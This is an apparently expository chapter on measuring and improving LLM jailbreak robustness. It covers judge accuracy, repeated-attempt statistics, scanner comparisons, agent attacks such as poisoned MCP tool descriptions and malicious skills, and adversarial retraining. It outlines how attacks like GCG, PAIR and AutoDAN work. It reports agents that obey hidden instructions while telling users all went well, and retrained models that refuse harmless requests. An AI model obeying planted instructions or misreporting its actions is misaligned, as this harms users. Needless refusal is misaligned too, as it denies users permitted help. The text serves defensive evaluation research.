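In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared the detectors in garak 0.13.2, 82% of which follow fixed rules, with a general-purpose judge, Grok 4.1. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 prompts and replies. Garak's detectors and Grok each labelled every reply. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

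Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, so the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in those 22 categories. Garak's detectors matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. The table shows how much these rates varied.

| Attack category | Garak's detector | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
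| Instructions hidden in other text | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Repeating memorised text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |

An accuracy of 2% is too low to result from ordinary mistakes, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The detector and GPT-5.2 were probably using opposite or unrelated definitions of success. On controversial topics, neither judge did much better than chance, perhaps because nobody had clearly defined what the model should have done.

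The 89% agreement may partly reflect similar instructions, since GPT-5.2 and Grok each worked from a general set of instructions about what makes an attack successful. To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 replies by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels. That supports using GPT-5.2 as a reference, although one person's labels can't measure how often people would disagree.

Only some of Garak's detectors need to be replaced with Grok. Garak's own detectors were more accurate in four of the 22 categories, mostly where success means that a particular string appears in the reply. Using Grok only for the few categories with the largest gains raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Using it for more categories raised accuracy to 88.6% for $1.66. Using it for all of them cost $5.25 and raised accuracy by less than one more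 percentage point.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

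| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

The formula applies to a single prompt, and using it with a success rate averaged over many prompts can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an audit uses 100 prompts and 5% of first attempts succeed. If every prompt has a 5% chance of success, then after ten attempts at each, about 40 will have succeeded at least once. If five prompts always succeed and the other 95 never do, only five will have succeeded. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by running each prompt several times.

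Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this pattern in Llama 2 chat models from 2023 when they tested 100 harmful requests under different sampling settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, more of the requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

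Simply repeating a request can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. An earlier study sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model once each, without any attack, and 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a new attack should have to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

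Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Over ten attempts, a judge that flags 5% of harmless replies would report a 40% attack success rate for a model that never gives a harmful reply. At 16%, the HarmBench classifier's rate, the figure would be about 82%. These calculations assume the judge's mistakes are independent. It may make the same mistake on similar replies, so the inflation could be smaller, but an auditor shouldn't rely on that.

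*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that correcting for judge precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, greatly lowered the success rates of several attacks. For attacks that rely on repeated attempts, a single flagged reply was poor evidence that the model had failed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flagged replies are real failures and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three is real is 87.5%.

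### When two success rates are comparable

Two audits of the same model can differ widely in their results. Each scanner has a set of prompts intended to make a model ignore its safety rules, and used its own judge. The table gives the success rates that Brokman and colleagues reported in 2024.

| Target model | garak, 802 prompts | PyRIT, 310 prompts | Giskard, 90 prompts | CyberSecEval, 251 prompts |
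|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |

GPT-4o's rate ranges from 8% to 55% depending on the scanner. The models' ranking also changes, with Command R the most vulnerable of the four on three scanners but the second safest on PyRIT. Testing one model with garak and another with PyRIT would therefore show almost nothing about which was safer.

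Differences between the prompts can explain part of such gaps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the earlier study, which were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies. The adult content category included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly didn't break it. Answering such questions is helpful, but the earlier study counted the answers as failures. The original researchers had reported a success rate of over 80% in the political category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took it as a sign that the policy wasn't working.

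The number of attempts can matter even more. One study compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack collected eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second spent 500 steps improving a string of added text and then collected a single reply. With 392 attempts, a request that has a 1% chance of success each time will succeed at least once 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show that the first method is better. A fairer test would also have collected 392 replies for the second attack, using the versions of the string it produced along the way.

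Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the judge may find one model's replies harder to assess. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge correctly assesses 80% of each model's replies. Their figures give the following results for 100 replies per model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
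| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points worse only because the judge flags its replies more readily. In one reported case, two judges often mistook safe answers from Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, for harmful ones because of the unusual way it gave them. A judge's errors can also make an attack seem more effective than it is, for example if the attack confuses the target into writing nonsense and the judge tends to flag nonsense.

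The earlier checklist for comparing classifiers therefore needs some additions for chat models:

- *Requests:* the full list, the policy that each one is meant to break, and the number that a person has checked against that policy.
- *Attempts:* the number of replies per request, the number of turns in each conversation, and whether one success was enough. Publishing the results of every attempt lets readers calculate the rate for any smaller number.
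- *Settings:* the system prompt (the application's standing instructions), the temperature and the maximum length of a reply.
- *Judge:* the exact model or rule, its instructions, the score that counts as a failure, and its two error rates on hand-labelled replies from each target.

If two published audits used different requests, judges or numbers of replies per model, a team can often save money by rerunning the comparison itself. It needs to use the same requests and judge for every model, collect the same number of replies from each, and calculate the sampling error over requests rather than replies.

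### Agents

An agent can fail in ways that don't appear in its replies. It can delete a file, send private data to a stranger, or obey an instruction hidden in a web page while telling the user that everything went well. An audit therefore has to examine the agent's actions and the software around it as well as its replies.

In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's weaknesses into four layers and match each layer with a different kind of test. They built Tencent's open-source AI-Infra-Guard on this scheme.

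| Layer | Example of a weakness | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that anyone on the internet can use without a password | Fixed rules that recognise known software and its known flaws |
| Tools | A tool whose description contains instructions that mislead the model | A language model that reads the tool's code and description |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals its system prompt or misuses a tool | Conversations with the running agent |
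| Model | A model that complies with a disguised harmful request | Many attacks on many requests, with a judge |

The tools layer includes servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to find and use outside tools. The model treats a tool's description as trusted information, so an attacker who controls the description can influence what the agent does. Checking the model alone would miss both this attack and an unprotected server, so an agent may be unsafe even if its model passes every test in garak.

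Yang and colleagues, who developed the tool, say that fixed rules produce almost no false positives on the flaws the rules describe, and that no other open-source tool covers all four layers. The first claim is plausible for known flaws because a rule can match a specific version of a specific program, but it can't detect a flaw that nobody has catalogued.

Some agent tests don't need a judge. The tester can plant a unique string, called a canary token, somewhere the agent should keep secret. If the string turns up in a reply, the agent has leaked it. AI-Infra-Guard uses this method in its conversations with agents. The absence of the string is weaker evidence, since the agent may have revealed the secret in other words or might reveal it on the next attempt.

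Conversations with an agent cost money and can hit request limits, so AI-Infra-Guard escalates its attacks in stages and has rules for when to stop. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes results harder to compare because two agents may receive different numbers and kinds of attack.

Skills are a newer target. These packages of instructions and code add abilities to an agent, and a malicious one can carry hidden instructions. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compares its own skill scanner with three others, from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent. The comparison's design avoids several of the problems described above. The researchers inserted known malicious instructions into skill files and gave every scanner the same files. Whenever a scanner used a language model, it was Claude Sonnet 5, and the researchers recorded the number and cost of each scanner's calls.

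A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each scanner's findings with a record of the flaws the researchers had inserted, and people reviewed 64 of its decisions. Matching a finding to a known flaw is easier than deciding whether an open-ended reply is harmful, so the judging model is less likely to make mistakes. However, inserted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than those real attackers write, and a scanner's developers may favour the kinds of flaw it handles well.

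## Retraining chat models on what an audit finds

Suppose an audit shows that a chat model refuses to explain how to steal a car, but explains it when the user puts the request in a short story. The developer can train the model to refuse such stories or block them with a filter. Either way, the same stories will probably no longer work in the next audit. It is harder to tell whether other ways of disguising the request still work, and whether the model still helps people who write crime fiction.

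### Four uses of a finding

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, distinguish model-level defences, which alter the model, from system-level defences, which add safeguards around it.

| What the developer does | How it works | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds refusals to the training data | The model trains on saved attacks, each paired with a refusal | The model |
| Trains against fresh attacks | A program searches for prompts that work on the current model, and the model trains on those | The model |
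| Changes internal representations | Training alters the numbers the model computes from a prompt, or software adjusts them while the model runs | The model, or only its calculations at run time |
| Adds a filter | A separate program checks prompts or replies and blocks some of them | Only the system around the model |

A developer can update a filter in a day without retraining the model. But if the model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the filter. Training protects every copy of the model, though it may change how the model answers harmless requests. Most of these methods also train on ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything.

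### HarmBench and the model it trained

Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models with 18 attacks in their HarmBench benchmark and found that no attack succeeded against every model and no model resisted every attack. They then trained their own model with a method they called R2D2.

The training attack was GCG, which adds a string of text to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until a compliant reply becomes likely. One string took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, too long to start afresh at every training step. The researchers instead kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving them. Each step had three parts:

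1. The program drew eight attacks from the pool and improved each with five more rounds of GCG against the current model.
2. It calculated how likely the model was to give the harmful reply and how likely it was to give a fixed refusal.
3. It updated the model to make the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.

If p is the probability of the harmful reply and q that of the refusal, training minimised

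−log(1 − p) − log q + the loss on ordinary conversations.

The program reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight processors.

GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need to include several different attacks. They also reported that R2D2 lost only a little ability, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. However, they named Zephyr 7B as the natural comparison for R2D2.

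In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) made that comparison and found a larger downside. They also trained their own Zephyr model, using attacks that shift the prompt's embeddings instead of changing its words. The attack rates in the table are for 40 HarmBench requests.

| | Zephyr | R2D2 | Trained on shifted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
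| GCG success rate | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN success rate | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR success rate | 87.5% | 60% | 10% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 42.5% | 99% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 5.74 | 5.51 |

R2D2 completely blocked GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR still succeeded on 60% of the 40 requests, although the rate is 40% in the paper's text. With so few requests, sampling error alone is about 15 percentage points either way, but PAIR worked far better than GCG on either figure. R2D2 lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.5 points, three times the loss HarmBench had reported.

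The harmless requests were 40 commands such as "Tell me a story", phrased like HarmBench's harmful ones. R2D2 refused 23 of them. It would tell a story when the user began with "Could you please", so it had partly learnt to refuse a style of sentence. Xhonneux and colleagues add that the polite phrasing also got R2D2 to comply with a request for bomb-making instructions. In their larger test, however, politely reworded harmful requests succeeded far less often against R2D2 (12.5%) than against Zephyr (52.5%), although their automatic judge missed some harmful replies.

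Common ability tests don't reveal this problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that surrounds a user's message in a chat product. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 general-knowledge questions, about 5%. A Zephyr model trained on shifted embeddings refused 217, so its near-perfect result on the 40 harmless requests also understates how often it refuses harmless questions.

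### Training on some attacks and testing on others

Training on embedding attacks is a useful test of generalisation because the model never trains on the written attacks it later faces. With one version of the method, GCG's success rate against Gemma 2B fell from 70% to 17.5%. The same training without attacks lowered it by only 2.5 points, so the attacks caused nearly all of the improvement. But the protection varied by attack. Against Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, while PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. These models date from 2023 or 2024.

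Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested more directly whether the choice of training attacks matters. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without giving the attacker any existing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The attacker's reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the refusal and one for keeping the original harmful aim, so a rewrite that made the request harmless received almost no reward.

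The researchers then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites and attacked it with five methods that it had not trained on. They used 100 requests from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. Their main measure, the StrongREJECT score, is 0 for a refusal and otherwise

(c + s − 2) / 8,

where c and s are a judge's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how convincing and how specific the reply is. A reply rated 3 on both scores 0.5. The table averages the two datasets.

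| Attack | Requests not refused | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 90.5% → 87.0% | 0.67 → 0.51 |
| TAP | 64.5% → 41.5% | 0.54 → 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 70.5% → 32.0% | 0.56 → 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 82.5% → 55.0% | 0.56 → 0.27 |
| Translation | 27.0% → 27.0% | 0.07 → 0.10 |

The paper's headline result is a 43% drop in the mean score. The share of requests the model didn't refuse fell by only 28%, from 67% to 48.5%. The rest of the drop in the score came from less convincing or less specific replies. On JailbreakBench, for example, the model refused 11% of PAIR's requests both before and after training, yet the score fell from 0.71 to 0.57. Some of this decline in the replies may reflect lost ability rather than added safety, because the model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50.

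Retraining left the average refusal rate unchanged for requests translated into languages such as Zulu, but the rate rose from 54% to 69% on BeaverTails and fell from 92% to 77% on JailbreakBench. Markasserithodi and colleagues call the drop on JailbreakBench minor because the replies contained little usable information. Even so, retraining made the model easier to attack in one way while making it harder to attack in others.

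As a control, they repeated the training with saved PAIR attacks instead of the discovered ones, keeping everything else the same. The mean score fell by 28.6% instead of 43.2%. The model trained on PAIR attacks did well against PAIR but much worse than the other model against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. A developer who trains only on the attack used in an audit should expect a similar result, though the experiment covers just one small model.

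CHASE also shows that testing with saved attacks can be misleading. PAIR prompts that had worked on other models never succeeded against the retrained one, which the paper notes equals the best published result. But when PAIR generated new prompts against the retrained model, using requests from the same benchmark, the model failed to refuse 89% of the time. The two tests used different judges, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

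In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why some training carries over to unseen attacks. They analysed 32 papers on attacks and could describe most new jailbreaks as combinations of techniques from earlier ones. They therefore trained models on many combinations of techniques instead of on complete attacks. They report that this improved robustness to unseen attacks with few needless refusals, and that covering more techniques mattered more than adding data. If they are right, an audit that records which techniques worked is more useful for training than one that only lists successful prompts.

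### Changing the model's internals

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found almost no difference between training on one kind of harmful prompt and training on three. The method selects some of a model's attention heads, which relate the words of a text to each other, and strengthens or weakens them. The researchers trained separate versions on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, and GCG attacks.

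| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |

The version trained on plain requests is the most informative, because it had seen no jailbreaks. It may have learnt to make better use of its existing ability to recognise harm, rather than to recognise particular attacks. The last two columns must come from different sets of prompts, since a model that answers 98% of harmless requests can't also refuse 10% of them. The over-refusal set probably contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

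Activation consistency training aims to keep a model's internal calculations the same whether or not attack text surrounds the request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested the method against fixed attack templates and an attacker trained separately against each model.

| Model | Fixed templates | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
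| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 4.5% | 94% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 0% |

In tests with fixed templates, GPT-OSS-20B looked fairly safe before this training, and the improvement afterward was small enough to be chance. Tests with the trained attacker showed a serious weakness before the training and a very large improvement after it. The study tested harmful requests that were not in the training data, but it did not hold out any types of attack, so it gives less evidence about how the model handles new ones.

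The developers ran these tests on their own defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested published defences that had blocked fixed sets of attacks, and found that attacks adapted to each defence could usually get past it.

Steering methods leave the trained weights unchanged and adjust the model's calculations while it runs. According to *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), existing versions learn from a fixed set of jailbreaks and fail on attacks outside it. The paper proposes simulating the internal effects of a jailbreak without using any known attack strategy.

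### Refusals of harmless requests

After training, the CHASE model answered only 44.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts designed to look dangerous. It refused none of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, but that dataset of everyday instructions had also supplied its harmless training examples.

| Type of safe prompt in XSTest | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
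| Definitions | 76% |
| Words with a harmless second meaning | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Safe contexts such as games and fiction | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this drawback also protects the model, because most jailbreaks found online rely on pretence or role play. The drawback may be acceptable in a bank's customer service assistant, which has little need to write stories, but it is a serious defect in a general assistant. The researchers acknowledge that the model reacts to how a request is framed rather than to what the user wants. R2D2 made a similar mistake with commands.

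Other training methods have the same side effect. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) trained models to assess the safety of their own reasoning step by step. Attacks succeeded less often on several models, but the Llama-based models became more likely to refuse safe prompts.

Even a small increase in the refusal rate for harmless requests matters, because they greatly outnumber attacks. If a service receives a million requests and 100 of them are attacks, refusing one more harmless request in every hundred means about 10,000 more refusals. An audit after retraining should therefore include ordinary requests from real users, as well as safe requests that resemble the attacks used in training.

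### Filters and combinations

Testers can make a filter look better by letting it block more harmless prompts. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) prevents this by setting its detector's threshold to flag a fixed share of XSTest, for example 10%, and keeping that threshold for every attack. The researchers trained the detector on about 5,500 prompts after removing the jailbreaks, so every attack in the test was new to it. The detector reads the model's internal calculations, so it works only where the developer has access to them.

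Many services combine a filter with a retrained model. Suppose the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model, without the filter, complies with 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of attacks succeed against both. The rate may be higher, because a disguise that gets past the filter may also work on the model. Combining them also increases needless refusals. If the filter blocks 2% of harmless requests and the model refuses 3% of the rest, the service rejects about 5% in total.

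Mazeika and colleagues also note that a compromised model can encode its reply so that an output filter doesn't recognise it. They therefore recommend combining filters with defences built into the model.

Nobody has found a combination of defences that is best everywhere. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two earlier comparisons, each of nine defences, and neither found one that was best in every case. Its procedure first discards defences that reduce usefulness too much, then measures how well the remaining ones stop attacks, and finally tests combinations. Checking usefulness first keeps a team from spending time attacking a system it would never release.

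### Can outsiders check a developer's figures?

Developers can report a model's robustness in its system card, the document that describes the model's capabilities and safety tests at release. An outsider with access to the model can run garak, PyRIT or OpenRT on it, but this produces a new measurement. For example, the averages Wang and colleagues obtained for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 depend on the attacks and judge they chose.

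The outsider needs every detail on the earlier checklists to reproduce a developer's own figure. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the permitted length of a reply could alter success rates by up to 30% when the judge looked for particular phrases. The public product may also have different filters from the version the developer tested. If a system card gives only a percentage and a benchmark name, outsiders can use open tools to check whether the figure is plausible, but not to confirm it.

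Publishing every test prompt makes an audit's results reproducible but also lets developers train on the prompts. HarmBench has 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and developers are asked not to tune their defences on the test requests. Because all the requests are public, the benchmark relies on developers to follow this rule.

### Higher costs or a better fit to the test

Some researchers see repeated auditing and retraining as a way to make attacks require steadily more effort. In CHASE, the mean StrongREJECT score was 43% below its starting point after one round of attack and training and 76% below after three. Even incomplete protection can help by giving the service more chances to notice an attacker and close the account. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so lowering p from 20% to 2% raises the average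 from five attempts to 50.

A more sceptical view is that retraining fits the model to the tests its developer already knows. Wang and colleagues take this view of current safety training, because leading models resist fixed templates but often fail against attacks that adapt over several turns. But adaptive attacks may just be stronger, and so would do better even against a model that had never trained on templates. The control experiment in CHASE is better evidence of narrow fitting, since training on PAIR attacks protected best against PAIR.

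The argument about attacker effort also assumes that an attacker keeps using the same method. Someone who failed with GCG against R2D2 could have switched to PAIR and succeeded on about half the requests. The number of attempts needed with the best available attack is therefore a better measure of effort than the number needed with the attack used in training.

Both effects can occur in the same model. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that many evaluations make it hard to tell broad improvement from overfitting to a known set of tests. Testing with attacks the developer has never seen could help distinguish the two. Suppose that known and withheld attacks both succeed 60% of the time before retraining. If known attacks then succeed 10% of the time and withheld attacks 15%, the model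 has become more robust in general. If the rates are instead 10% and 55%, it has mostly learnt the known attacks.

An outside group could follow the earlier protocol for classifiers, giving the control model ordinary safety training and counting the harmless requests that each version refuses. It could also record the number of queries before the first success, which would show whether an attack that still works now takes more queries.

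The withheld set should include attacks that differ from those the developer knows in technique, not just in wording. If Dabas and colleagues are right that most new attacks recombine old techniques, unfamiliar prompts could still be an easy test for a model trained on those techniques. Attacks invented after the model finished training would also be useful.

Keeping the attacks secret is difficult when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the test prompts end up in the developer's logs. The outside group could run the test on isolated machines, replace the attacks after each use, or require the developer not to keep or train on the prompts.
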